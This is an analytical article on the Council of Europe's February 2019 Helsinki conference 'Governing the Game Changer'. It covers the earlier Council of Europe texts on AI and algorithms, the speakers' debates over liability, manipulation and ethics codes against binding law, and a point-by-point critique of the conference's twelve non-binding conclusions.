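# "Governing the Game Changer": The Council of Europe's Helsinki Conference on Artificial Intelligence, February 2019

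## The Council of Europe and artificial intelligence before February 2019

On 26 and 27 February 2019 the Council of Europe and the Finnish government held a conference in Helsinki, "Governing the Game Changer", on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It ended with twelve non-binding conclusions. People remember it mainly because, within seven months, the Council of Europe's governments had set up CAHAI, the committee whose work led to the first binding international treaty on AI.

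### How the organisation works

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. European governments founded it in 1949. According to the Council of Europe's *Stocktaking of the Finnish Presidency of the Committee of Ministers* (2019), it had 47 member states with some 830 million people in 2019. It now has 46 members. Its best-known creations are the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the convention.

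The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, makes the Council of Europe's decisions. The ministers meet about once a year, and the rest of the time their permanent representatives in Strasbourg, the Ministers' Deputies, act for them. The Deputies meet far more often. They held their 1,337th meeting in February 2019, while the ministers' session that May was only their 129th. Texts adopted in the Committee's name in this period were therefore usually adopted by the Deputies.

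The states take turns in the chair for six months each. Many documents from 2019 call this turn the presidency, but "chairmanship" is less confusing. Finland's foreign minister, Timo Soini (2018), said in *Speech by Minister Soini at the Hand over ceremony* that a country's turn comes about once every 20 years. The country in the chair picks themes and hosts conferences, but it cannot make decisions without the other governments.

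The Secretary General heads the Council of Europe's permanent staff. Thorbjørn Jagland of Norway held the post at the time of the Helsinki conference. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, debates issues and sends recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which must reply but does not have to accept them.

The Committee of Ministers also issues recommendations, addressed to all member states. These are soft law, meaning that governments ask one another to follow them but have no legal duty to do so. A convention is a treaty that governments negotiate. It is legally binding only on the states that choose to ratify it, which they often do years later. States outside Europe can also join many of the conventions.

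The Council of Europe's earlier treaties on data protection and cybercrime explain much of its confidence about AI. Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, was the first international treaty on personal data, written when hardly any country had a data protection law. By the time of the Helsinki conference, 53 countries had ratified it, including some outside the Council of Europe, according to Mondaq's *Council Of Europe Releases Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence And Data Protection*. The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime spread further, with seventy parties from all continents some twenty years later, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights*.

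Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for information society questions, cited both treaties when he introduced the AI work at an internet governance meeting in June 2019, in a session transcribed in EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019). He also cited the organisation's convention on biomedicine, which he credited with banning human cloning while the technology was still in development. This is arguably the closer parallel for AI, since in both cases governments acted before they knew what the technology would become. However, even treaties open to countries worldwide bind only those that choose to join. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, joined the cybercrime convention but never joined Convention 108.

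### From the Assembly's request to the ministers' declaration

The parliamentarians asked for rules on AI nearly two years before Helsinki. On 28 April 2017, on a report by Jean-Yves Le Déaut, they adopted the recommendation Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). Much of it concerned the merging of computing with biotechnology and brain science, and the "augmented" human being who might result. But the Assembly also asked the Committee of Ministers for guidelines on AI proper, and some of its requests were bold:

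- Responsibility for an act always lies with a human being. The creators, owners and managers of an AI system could not escape it by pointing to the machine's independent decision.
- Courts that use AI should follow a common set of standards.
- Every machine, robot or AI artefact should remain under human control, and humans should be able to take back any power they give it.
- People should gain new rights, among them a right to refuse profiling or location tracking, and a right for elderly and disabled people in care to choose contact with a human being over a robot.

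None of this was binding. The Deputies' reply of 17 October 2017, published under the same title as the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), was favourable but committed them to little. They agreed with the "general thrust" and listed work already under way on bioethics, disability, profiling and, above all, the modernisation of Convention 108. They offered no new instrument on AI and did not take up the Assembly's points about courts or keeping machines under human control.

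The modernised convention still offered part of an answer. Its drafters proposed that nobody should be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was made solely by automated processing, without having their views considered. People could also ask for the reasoning behind such processing. These would be binding treaty obligations. But even revising an existing treaty was slow. In comments attached to the reply, the bureau of the convention's own committee regretted that the work was still unfinished six years after it began. Governments agreed on the text in 2018, and it was still awaiting ratifications when the Helsinki conference opened.

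Meanwhile, the Committee of Ministers had asked for a study of how algorithms affect human rights and of the "possible regulatory implications". A committee of experts on internet intermediaries, with the academic Benjamin Wagner as rapporteur, completed it in December 2017, and the Council of Europe published it the following March as *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018). The experts examined the rights in turn, from fair trial and privacy to social benefits and free elections. They doubted that the usual distinction between automated and human decisions meant much in practice. A person who formally decides, for instance, whether to remove a post from a social network often lacks the time or context to do more than approve what the algorithm has prepared. That makes it hard for anyone affected to learn the reasons for the decision, and so to get a remedy.

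The experts thought it unclear whether effective regulation was "even feasible" while so many of the technologies were in their infancy, and they admitted to having far too little information for well-founded decisions. Still, they wrote that states, rather than companies, should devise ways to hold algorithms accountable, and they suspected that some of the talk about "ethics" might be a tactical move to avoid strict rules. Their nine conclusions included calls for human rights impact assessments before any public authority uses algorithmic decision-making, redress for people it harms, and certification and auditing. They also opposed any general duty on internet companies to monitor content automatically. The last conclusion was that the Council of Europe should go on to develop standards for its members. The study expressed only its authors' opinions and had no official standing.

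The follow-up fell to a new expert committee on automated data processing and AI, which the documents mostly call MSI-AUT. The Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing* contains its terms of reference, which ran from January 2018 to December 2019. Seven of its thirteen members represented governments, and the Secretary General appointed the other six as independent experts. The committee had €34,100 a year to pay for two two-day meetings. Its three tasks were to prepare a "possible standard setting instrument" on algorithms, to study how AI and other new digital technologies affect fundamental rights, and to study defamation law across borders, which has little to do with AI.

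The instrument, the organisation's most general text on algorithms, was a recommendation to the member states. A first version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation on human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2018), was ready on 12 November 2018. Its drafters wanted states to evaluate and address the effects of both public and private algorithmic systems. The committee was still revising it three weeks after the Helsinki conference. According to the minutes in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019), members asked for a clearer account of what states should do about the systems they build or buy themselves, and of the laws they must pass to prevent violations by companies. The committee finalised the draft in November 2019, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it in April 2020. LexBlog's *AI Update* (2020) described the draft as non-binding guidance on how states should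 legislate.

The committee asked one of its members, the Birmingham law professor Karen Yeung, to write the study on AI. *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies* (Yeung, 2018), then in draft, examined who bears responsibility when such systems threaten or violate rights. When her colleagues discussed the draft in March 2019, they wanted it to be clear that the main goal was "a reinvigoration of the human rights protection system, rather than an overhaul". They accepted that an independent study could go further than the draft recommendation and raise problems that the recommendation did not yet address.

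Two narrower texts appeared before the conference. In December 2018 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body that advises on how courts work, issued an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Its five principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency with impartiality and fairness, and control by the user. *The CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence* (2018), the Council of Europe's presentation note, describes the charter as the first European instrument of its kind, addressed to legal technology companies as well as public bodies. The charter dealt with a subject the Assembly had raised in 2017, when it asked for common standards for courts, but it was not binding on judges, ministries or start-ups.

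On 25 January 2019 the committee of Convention 108 adopted the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence and data protection* (2019). These set out baseline measures for policy makers, developers, manufacturers and service providers to keep AI applications from undermining the right to data protection. The Deputies had told the Assembly in their 2017 reply that the committee would turn to AI. Although the convention is binding on its parties, the guidelines add no new obligations. They also cover only data protection, and some of the harms that worried the experts fell outside that field.

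The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019), the last and most ambitious text before Helsinki, addressed those harms. MSI-AUT wrote it, and the Deputies adopted it unchanged on 13 February 2019, less than two weeks before the conference. It begins by observing that machine learning can be used not only to predict choices but also to influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes without people noticing. It argues that, at sufficient scale, this threatens people's ability to form their own opinions, and with it the idea that people are equal and independent moral agents, on which both human rights and democracy rest.

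The ministers encouraged states to consider protections for data that go beyond "current notions of personal data protection and privacy". The reasoning is that targeting can harm a whole society, for example by affecting an election, even where each individual's data are handled lawfully. They also wanted public debates on the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation, effective legal guarantees against such manipulation, and a review of the rules on political campaigning. One practice they named was political redlining, in which a campaign addresses only the voters it is most likely to sway. They were cautious about regulation in general, pointing to the need to assess critically whether stronger measures were necessary.

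The declaration is not legally binding, since the ministers only "encourage" and "draw attention". They also conceded that the effects they feared were still "underexplored", which makes the declaration better evidence of political concern than of proven harm. Still, the ministers could commission a treaty, and they had now said formally that existing data protection law might not be enough.

### Finland's turn in the chair

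Finland held the chairmanship from 21 November 2018 to 17 May 2019, and it had more pressing problems than AI. Russia had stayed out of the Parliamentary Assembly's work since 2014 and was not paying its membership fees, as the Finnish ambassador Satu Mattila-Budich explained in Finland Abroad's *Artificial intelligence poses challenges for strengthening the European human rights system*. In its closing stocktaking, Finland said that the organisation had been in "deep political, economic and institutional crisis" when its chairmanship began, and that it had worked hard to repair relations between the ministers and the Assembly.

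The programme, *Finlands ordförandeskap i Europarådets ministerkommitté* (Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2018), had three priorities: strengthening the system of human rights and the rule of law, equality and women's rights, and openness and inclusion with a focus on young people. AI came under the first rather than being a priority in its own right. The Finns reasoned that a system of rights must be able to respond quickly to new threats if it is to last. Soini linked this to the reform of the organisation then under discussion, which he called a useful opportunity to consider future questions such as AI. The Council of Europe was in crisis and had something to gain from showing that it was still needed, though the Finnish documents are less blunt about this.

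Finland also had domestic reasons. It was digitalising the work of its courts, and the justice minister, Antti Häkkänen, warned that this required special attention to judicial independence and citizens' legal protection. Soini wanted the country to play an active part in settling the ethical and legal questions. The foreign and justice ministries ran the conference, with the economic affairs ministry in an advisory role, so the event was more about law than industry.

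The programme listed questions about how AI affects human rights, democracy, security and accountability, and whether badly designed algorithms neglect minorities or create new difficulties for them. It also included the question of whether existing instruments are broad and effective enough or need developing. This question mattered most, because the need for any new instrument depended on the answer. If the European Convention on Human Rights and the data protection convention already covered the harms, governments needed to enforce those conventions better. Otherwise, someone would have to write new rules and then decide whether to make them binding.

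The Finns left this question open for AI. They were less hesitant about criminal law, where the same programme states that advances in digitalisation made it necessary to add to the organisation's tools, above all to the cybercrime convention. *Ethical questions on AI under discussion in Helsinki*, the conference announcement by the Finnish Ministry of Justice and Ministry for Foreign Affairs, asked whether existing norms protect people adequately or should "be modified".

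The organisers' concept note, *Governing the Game Changer* (Council of Europe, 2019), was less neutral. It acknowledged that the implications of AI were uncertain, but it called for "decisive action" and described coordinated global action as indispensable, without saying whether that meant a treaty.

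## The two days in Helsinki: who spoke and what they disagreed about

The organisers expected 300 people at Finlandia Hall and about 400 came, according to *AI Conference at Finlandia Hall gathered nearly 400 participants*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. In his opening speech, *Ulkoministeri Soinin puhe tekoälyseminaarissa*, Soini said that most of the many earlier events on AI had looked at the technology and paid too little attention to human rights and the rule of law.

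The programme had one panel for each of the Council of Europe's three stated values. The panels on human rights and democracy took place on the first day, and the panel on the rule of law on the second. Three short introductory talks preceded the first panel. At the end, the moderators reported on their sessions, and the conference adopted its conclusions.

Public officials made up more than half of the speakers listed in the brochure that the Council of Europe printed in April 2019. Finland sent its foreign and justice ministers, and France its justice minister, Nicole Belloubet. The panels included officials from Germany and Estonia and representatives of the European Commission, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and UNESCO. Campaign groups had fewer speakers, with one each from Privacy International and the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases over digital rights. Oliver Süme,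 chairman of the internet industry association eco, and John Frank, a Microsoft vice-president, represented business. Nobody from Google, Amazon or Facebook was on the list, although speakers often brought up a scandal over Facebook's data.

Frank opened the "AI in Action" exhibition late on the first afternoon. It combined demonstration stands with talks, most of them scheduled for ten minutes (Council of Europe, 2019). The exhibitors described in the Council of Europe's *AI in Action* were mostly Finnish, among them the cities of Helsinki and Espoo, the state research centre VTT, and Saidot, a start-up selling tools to make AI systems more transparent. A Russian company, Pravoved.ru, brought a "robot-lawyer" that the company said had already helped 8,000 people. The programme also included critics. The University of Helsinki and the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch spoke about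 blind spots in the public sector's use of automated decisions, and Vladan Joler presented a visual essay on the labour, energy and raw materials behind an AI system.

### Who answers for a machine's decisions

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, gave the first scene-setting talk. She argued that people build AI intentionally and are therefore responsible for it, down to each of its building blocks. In one of the conference interviews listed by the Council of Europe, she also argued against declaring robots "legal persons", a status companies already have. If robots had it, they could bear liability, and their makers might escape it. The Parliamentary Assembly had taken a similar position in 2017.

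Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, followed with a seemingly opposite claim. She said that she could take the state to court if a state actor harmed her, but she could not sue an algorithm. Her speech, the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2019), included two cases. In Estonia, the authorities had reformed support for people with reduced ability to work and used algorithms to reassess them automatically. Campaigners told her that the health records were incomplete, that officials had not interviewed enough people in person, and that some disabled people had lost benefits as a result. In France, school leavers had complained that Parcoursup, the national university admissions system, discriminated against applicants from certain schools. In January 2019, the Defender of Rights, an independent French watchdog, called on the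 government to publish how the system and the universities assessed applications. He considered the use of an applicant's home address or school potentially discriminatory.

Public authorities ran the systems in both cases, so there was somebody to sue, and the remark about suing an algorithm does not quite fit. The harder problem was finding out what the system had done, and Mijatović herself said the lack of information made it difficult to establish accountability. She and Bryson therefore disagreed less than it sounds, since Bryson was describing what the law could do and Mijatović what happens when the people affected cannot see how a decision was made. Mijatović's evidence was also preliminary, as it consisted of campaigners' reports and an ombudsman's concerns rather than court judgments.

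Clara Neppel of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, compared AI with aviation. Joe McNamee, listed as the conference's rapporteur (Council of Europe, 2019), developed her comparison that November in a session transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Human Rights and AI Wrongs* (2019). He pointed out that an airliner can have millions of parts from hundreds of suppliers, yet nobody concludes that it is impossible to assign responsibility for a failure or that safety rules unreasonably burden innovation.

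This is a good answer to the claim that AI is too complex for liability rules, but it helps less with harms that nobody notices. A plane crash is obvious, whereas a person who is refused a benefit may never learn that an algorithm played a part. In the third scene-setting talk, David Kaye, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, argued that no remedy can work unless people know that they have been subject to an algorithmic decision and have information about its logic (Kaye, 2019, *AI and human rights at the Council of Europe*). He included decisions that a system suggests and a human approves, which the Council of Europe's experts had worried about in their study of algorithms.

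Kaye also called AI a "bias technology". He meant that its basic function is to discriminate among possible choices, and that in doing so it can easily reproduce discrimination between people. Other speakers, addressing the same issue, warned that a society that relies on old data for new problems may find it harder to change.

Speakers on the first panel proposed different ways to govern AI. Michael O'Flaherty, who directed the Fundamental Rights Agency, wanted AI "streamlined" into existing human rights systems. Aidan White, a journalist and president of the Ethical Journalism Network, wanted a new, independent international panel of experts like the one on climate change. His proposal is recorded in a participant's tweet, collected in the Ethical Journalism Network's *Impacts of artificial intelligence development on human rights* (2019).

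### Private thoughts and public debate

Karen Yeung, who moderated that panel, said that until recently nobody could know what another person was thinking, but technology increasingly makes it possible to infer this. She called the challenges "possibly existential" because they concern individual autonomy and the capacity for self-determination. The ministers had expressed much the same worry in their declaration on manipulation.

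Kaye connected it to the freedom to hold opinions, a right that he said gets little attention in case law. He conceded that influence is not new, since newspaper editors have always chosen what goes on the front page and advertisers have always tried to create desires. The new element, in his view, is that companies or states can quietly and opaquely choose what people see, without being accountable for it. He asked at what point this becomes coercion or manipulation that violates the right, but did not offer a test. At a minimum, he wanted users to have knowledge, choice and control. He said labels on sponsored search results and political advertisements might help slightly but did not deal with the scale of the problem.

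Damian Tambini of the London School of Economics, who moderated the panel on democracy, argued that democracy depends on both elections and the deliberation between them, through which people form their opinions. Bots, fake profiles and social network algorithms could distort both, and he thought that AI was already having a huge impact. He spoke of "something of a democratic emergency", while the ministers had used more careful language in their declaration.

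Speakers cited Cambridge Analytica more than any other example. The British political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Jagland (2019), in *High level Conference*, cited the firm's role in the Brexit referendum as a case of electoral interference, but the UK's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the firm had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

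According to the organisers, speakers concluded from the scandal that regulators need strong powers, that the public learns of such problems late, and that the harm can be very large. These lessons hold without the Brexit claim, but they are mainly about enforcement. Europe already had data protection laws when the firm collected the data, so the case is a stronger argument for better-equipped regulators than for a new treaty on AI.

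Belloubet offered a more concrete response in her speech, the French Ministry of Justice's *Maîtriser les règles du jeu* (2019), describing the law against the manipulation of information that France had passed in December 2018. The law required platforms with more than five million visitors a month to reveal who paid more than €100 for sponsored information. During elections, a judge would have 48 hours to rule on false or misleading claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means, and could order a platform to remove them or block access to a site. She also suggested requiring the removal of hateful messages within 24 hours, backed by heavy fines, and thought AI would probably help to find them.

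Kaye spoke the same morning and warned against measures of this kind, though he did not mention France. He criticised the EU's debates on terrorist content and hate speech, and Article 13 of its draft copyright directive, because he thought they pushed companies towards filters that block material as users upload it. He added that the technology companies themselves encouraged confidence in these tools. He saw pressure for instant removal as a template for using AI in "deeply problematic ways", because it would leave decisions about lawful speech to software.

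This disagreement was arguably deeper than the one over ethics codes. Belloubet and Kaye both wanted binding law, but she wanted it to make platforms act faster, and he feared that faster action would mean automated censorship. His objection applies less to her court procedure than to her 24-hour rule, because there a judge decides and the platform carries out the order.

### Judges and code

Jean Lassègue of the French research centre CNRS, who moderated the rule of law panel, opened with a philosophical question about where legality comes from when a system applies code. He said that laws and code are both written, but people can read and interpret a law, whereas code is "mute writing". In practice, judges give reasons that a losing party can dispute, and a program's instructions do not serve as such reasons even when they are public.

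Paul Mahoney, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, was more reassuring. Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft, who was in the audience, recalled at the Internet Governance Forum that he had shown how the European Convention on Human Rights could apply to AI because it is, in a sense, technology-neutral. This supports O'Flaherty's view that much of the necessary law already exists, but leaves open whether a person harmed by an opaque system could gather enough evidence to win a case.

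The governments were more interested in making court decisions searchable than in having AI decide cases. A 2016 French law required all judgments delivered in public to be published online, and Belloubet expected AI to help judges analyse them without taking over their role. To protect privacy, the courts would first have to hide anything that could identify the people involved. Finland's justice ministry was using AI for this step, and at the exhibition it showed Anoppi, a project to remove personal details from court decisions semi-automatically.

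Belloubet was also wary of excluding people. She described online access to the French courts as an additional option that nobody would be forced to use, with courthouse staff to help people unfamiliar with computers.

### Ethics codes or binding law

The main dispute in Helsinki was whether ethical principles for AI, together with companies' own rules, could be enough. Dozens of companies, governments and professional bodies had published such principles by early 2019, and an expert group set up by the European Commission was finishing another set. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, discussed them on the democracy panel.

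Secretary General Jagland had raised the idea of a treaty in his opening speech, before the panels began. He asked for a mix of binding and non-binding frameworks, possibly including a binding "Framework Convention" on the design, development and use of AI, and invited participants to contribute their thoughts.

Kaye made the fullest case against relying on codes of ethics. He accepted that such codes, and institutions to support them, could be an important complement to legally binding human rights commitments, but rejected them as a substitute. He said that self-regulation by companies alone would not be tolerable in the long term. He wanted companies and governments to open their systems to scrutiny from conception to use, and thought that states might need to require disclosure by law. He also said that public institutions had so far failed to create a model for courts and other independent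 bodies to identify and remedy violations.

He did not ask for a new AI treaty, though. He wanted to put at the centre law that was largely in force already: the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He added the UN Guiding Principles on business and human rights, which are themselves soft law. Mijatović took a similar view. She said "injecting ethics" into AI was not enough, but she wanted states to apply the existing human rights framework to companies as well as public bodies, and to strengthen independent oversight. A speaker could therefore reject ethics as a substitute for law and still see no need for a new convention.

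Finland's justice minister, Antti Häkkänen, was more cautious about new legislation. He grouped self-regulation and ethical guidelines with current law as ways to keep technological progress in line with human rights, and said that legislators must be ready to act in new areas "if needs arise". In the Ministry of Justice's account of his speech, *Minister of Justice Häkkänen* (2019), he stressed transparency and close cooperation between the public and private sectors, and described self-regulation as necessary too. He and Kaye differed mostly over what should happen in the meantime. Kaye thought that self-regulation alone was running out of time, whereas Häkkänen gave it a lasting role and left new legislation until somebody had shown a need for it. His caution had some support in the experts' earlier study of algorithms. The risk is that needs come to light late, as other speakers had concluded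 from Cambridge Analytica.

Markku Suksi, a professor at Åbo Akademi University in Finland who moderated the closing session, argued that nobody can regulate AI itself, but legislators can and must regulate its procedures, its consequences and liability for it. He also said that regulation should enable AI as well as limit it. Kutterer made a version of this argument at the Internet Governance Forum, where she said that baseline rules help companies that want to do the right thing keep doing it.

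It is harder to tell what industry argued in Helsinki itself. In his closing speech, published by the Council of Europe, Jan Kleijssen reported that Kaye and "representatives of industry" had said binding rules were needed. He did not identify the industry representatives, and he himself favoured exploring a legal instrument. The organisers' account of Microsoft's opening address instead emphasises private companies' responsibilities and what they were already doing about them. By November, Microsoft was clearly asking for law in one area, facial recognition. None of this shows that industry in general supported a treaty covering all of AI.

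Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, had made stronger demands the week before. Its *Europe poised to lead on rights-respecting artificial intelligence?* called good regulation essential and argued that society does not have to accept AI everywhere. It said that nobody should deploy AI in some areas, and that the public should not have to prove why. It also said that AI was becoming the default and civil society was scrambling to develop safeguards afterwards. Access Now addressed these demands mainly to the European Union, which could pass laws binding on companies. On the first day of the conference, its director, Brett Solomon, added on Twitter that ethics mattered but that human rights were universal and enforceable.

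Access Now asked whether AI should be used at all in some areas, a question most of the argument over ethics and law skipped. Ethical guidelines and laws can both place careful conditions on a system that perhaps nobody should have built. Shifting the burden of proof would change more, because a ministry or company would have to justify a system before using it. But Access Now did not specify which uses it wanted to rule out or who would judge the proof, and governments would have had to settle both.

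The organisers reported in the brochure that speakers who mentioned soft law and "ethics" were highly sceptical of relying on them in place of binding law, although many considered them useful complements. The speeches by Kaye and Mijatović support this account, while Häkkänen's fits it less well. The organisers gave no names or numbers, and their organisation specialises in treaties. McNamee, the rapporteur, was hardly neutral either. At the Internet Governance Forum he dismissed "ethics" as a lobbying buzzword when people offer it as a replacement for a predictable legal framework. The organisers' message was milder in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of Europe news item published the day the conference closed, where they called for more research, understanding, trust, transparency and cooperation, and did not mention binding law.

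## The twelve conclusions: what they ask for and what they leave out

The two-day conference produced a two-page text, the Council of Europe's *Conclusions from the Conference* (2019), with a preamble and twelve numbered points. It describes the points as "guidance" inspired by the debate, which is a weaker claim than saying that the participants agreed on them.

The Council of Europe's programme allowed 45 minutes for the closing session, in which the three moderators were to report on their panels, the organisers were to compile the conclusions from the discussion, and the conference was to adopt them. Officials had probably written most of the text beforehand, and it is unclear whether anyone in the hall could propose changes. The Helsinki conclusions have no signatures and no line giving the date and meeting of their adoption, which Committee of Ministers texts such as the declaration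 on manipulation have. They are the statement of a conference, and no state took on a duty by sending a minister.

Nobody has clearly claimed authorship of the conclusions. On the Council of Europe's web page *Artificial intelligence Helsinki conference conclusions*, the organisers credit them to Aeva Aittoniemi and Patrick Penninckx, which may mean that they wrote the text or only that they presented it. Neither was on the programme. Penninckx was head of the Information Society Department, according to the Council of Europe's minutes of a meeting that March, and his department had organised the conference with the Finns. Part of point 11 closely matches a sentence from Häkkänen, the Finnish justice minister, that the Council of Europe printed in its brochure, so either his staff had seen a draft or the drafters borrowed from him.

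### The twelve points

Points 1 to 3 are about why governments should act. AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law for better and worse, so governments must put it at the top of their political agendas and respond in a "timely and thoughtful" way. This is the only demand addressed to governments alone, and a government could meet it by publishing a strategy paper.

Point 2 is more a claim than a demand. It states that the economic benefits of AI "cannot be realised" without respect for the values of democratic societies. This is doubtful as a statement of fact, since a company can make money from a system that discriminates or manipulates. It works better as a statement about which benefits are worth having. Point 3 requires "all states and all stakeholder groups" to coordinate their efforts and share information and good practices, but a conference in Helsinki could not require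 anything of a government in Asia or a company in California.

The demands are more practical when they concern the assessment of AI systems. Under point 4, developers should be "human-centric", and the benefits, risks and appropriateness of AI in a specific context should be assessed openly and accountably throughout development. Point 9 is firmer and extends to deployment, saying that AI tools "must" undergo risk assessment "in line with applicable principles", but it does not specify the principles or who should carry out the assessment. The conclusions also call for all automated processes to be designed so that a human reviewer can scrutinise them, though here the wording is "should" rather than "must".

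Points 5 and 7 deal with knowledge. Point 5 calls for investment in independent research, across disciplines, into how AI affects individuals and societies in concrete settings. Under point 7, the public needs to understand the risks and benefits, learn new skills and have "due" trust in AI applications. The word "due" matters because more trust is an improvement only if the systems deserve it. Neither point specifies who should pay for the research or teach the skills. Mijatović had been more direct in her speech the day before, which the Council of Europe published. She said states should promote "AI literacy", above all through schools, and acknowledged that this might be expensive.

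Under point 6, which is a single sentence, effective supervision and democratic oversight "must be in place" for the design, development and deployment of AI. Point 8 adds mechanisms to prevent human rights violations, discrimination and bias, with particular attention to vulnerable groups, and "active engagement from all actors". Neither point covers the supervisors' independence, budget or powers. In the closing remarks published by the Council of Europe, Jan Kleijssen, the director in charge of its AI work, went further and asked for strong mandates, the capacity to enforce, and risk assessments that lead to precautionary measures.

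The strongest demand in the text, in point 9, is that effective remedies must exist in both the public and the private sphere whenever somebody *alleges* a human rights violation. A person would therefore need a way to complain, including against a company, before proving anything. However, the conclusions leave it to others to create the remedies.

Under point 10, AI may support trained judges, but humans must keep authority over the content of the law and over legal systems, and algorithmic calculation should not compromise equality before the law. The point is probably addressed to legislators and justice ministries. The principle is clear, but its limits are vague. A judge who signs whatever the software suggests would arguably still satisfy the wording, since the software is only "supporting" the judge. The ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, then two months old, went into more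 detail.

Point 11 states that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights apply whatever AI changes, and "must be complied with". Ethical guidelines and self-regulation are "additional tools". This is the most legally definite point, but it creates no new law, because the convention already bound every member state and the Universal Declaration is not a treaty. The convention does not bind companies directly, so its effect on them depends on what states require of them.

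The press summary of 27 February is a poor guide to the conclusions. In it, the Council of Europe garbled point 11, writing that AI itself "must be compiled with". The organisers corrected this in the version on the conclusions' own page. Both versions omit the sentence on ethics and reduce point 9 to the remark that algorithmic transparency is crucial, leaving out the risk assessments, the human reviewer and the remedies.

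Point 12 has the clearest addressee. Besides a general call for research, it contains a list of tasks for the Council of Europe, which should:

- continue to develop recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct for particular sectors;
- monitor what AI does to the "collective foundations" of democratic societies;
- continue to look for gaps in whether existing rules apply and whether anyone can enforce them;
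- assess, on that basis, the need for further measures.

Two of these tasks were already under way, but the distinction between applying and enforcing is useful because the Cambridge Analytica scandal had been mainly a failure of enforcement.

The conclusions seldom use strong verbs when they name who should act. Most of the things that "must" happen are assigned to nobody, while the Council of Europe is given definite tasks that it only "should" carry out. The conclusions never mention companies as such, although companies build most AI systems.

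### An illustration: ranking welfare claims

The following example and its numbers are invented. A public authority receives 10,000 welfare claims a month and has enough staff to check 500 of them closely. It buys a model that ranks the claims by how likely they are to contain errors. Officials check the top 500, which delays payment of those claims by six weeks, and pay the rest at once. Disabled people make 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, and officials check 150 of those. Disabled people therefore have a 15% chance of being checked, compared with just under 4% for everyone else.

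Under point 4, the authority should have asked whether ranking people is appropriate for welfare at all. It should also have weighed quicker payment for most claimants against the delay for 500, in a way that outsiders could follow. Point 6 requires a body to supervise the system and a way for elected representatives to oversee it. Under point 8, the authority needs a mechanism to prevent discrimination, so it could not just wait for disabled claimants to complain. Point 9 adds a risk assessment, a design that lets an official examine why a claim ranked high, and an effective remedy for any claimant who alleges a violation of their rights.

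Taking these demands seriously would change quite a lot. For example, the authority could not buy a model if the seller refused to tell anyone how it works, or offer claimants only a telephone line.

The conclusions do not settle who assesses the risk. The authority could do it or leave it to the company that sold the model, and both would have an interest in a favourable result. The conclusions also do not settle what level of risk is too high, or who should decide. Disabled people's claims may be more complicated and contain more mistakes, in which case even a good model would select them more often, but the drafters set no threshold for judging whether a nearly fourfold difference is acceptable. They set no particular consequence for a breach either. The authority might have to switch the model off, compensate people or reopen old cases, or it might carry on as before.

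Existing human rights law, to which point 11 refers, would fill some of this gap. The European Convention prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the rights it protects, and a court could ask the authority to justify the difference. But the court would do so only after the harm, and only if someone noticed it. The drafters praised transparency but included no duty to inform the person concerned, which Kaye had treated in *AI and human rights at the Council of Europe* as a precondition for any remedy. A claimant who waits six weeks may well attribute the delay to an ordinary backlog.

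The twelve conclusions also leave out data quality, which the Council of Europe's experts were then covering in their draft recommendation. In the Estonian case that Mijatović described, the health records behind the algorithm were reportedly incomplete, so a reviewer could have understood the algorithm perfectly and still approved the wrong result.

### What the drafters left out

The drafters did not call for a treaty or mention the framework convention that Jagland had raised, though the phrase "further measures" in point 12 is broad enough to include it. Right after the session in which the conference adopted the text, Kleijssen announced three steps. Two of them, examining the gaps in existing rules and continuing with recommendations, match point 12 closely. The third, exploring the feasibility of a legal instrument that would set a general framework for AI, went beyond the conclusions.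 The foreign ministers added a similar item in May, when they reused much of point 12 in the Council of Europe's *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (2019).

The conclusions do not define AI either. The Council of Europe's concept note refers to AI "in the form of machine learning techniques", which would exclude a program that follows rules written by hand. The preamble to the conclusions begins with "information processing technology and machine learning tools", and part of point 9 covers "all automated processes". It is therefore unclear whether the welfare authority could avoid most of the points by replacing its model with a simple scoring formula, even though claimants might suffer in the same way.

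The conclusions do not prohibit any use of AI. Point 4 allows for a finding that AI is inappropriate in a given context, but assessors would have to decide this case by case. Access Now had wanted some areas ruled out in advance. Kleijssen cited the Council of Europe's ban on human cloning as a "prime example of a red line" for a technology, but he did not propose one for AI. He mentioned facial recognition and self-driving cars only as subjects on which the organisation might give guidance.

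The conclusions also set no deadlines. Responses should be "timely", but nobody has to report by a certain date on what they have done. More surprisingly, the conclusions never mention "privacy" or "data", although the organisation's data protection treaty was its best claim to experience in the field. The drafters may have thought that the European Convention, which protects private life, covered this.

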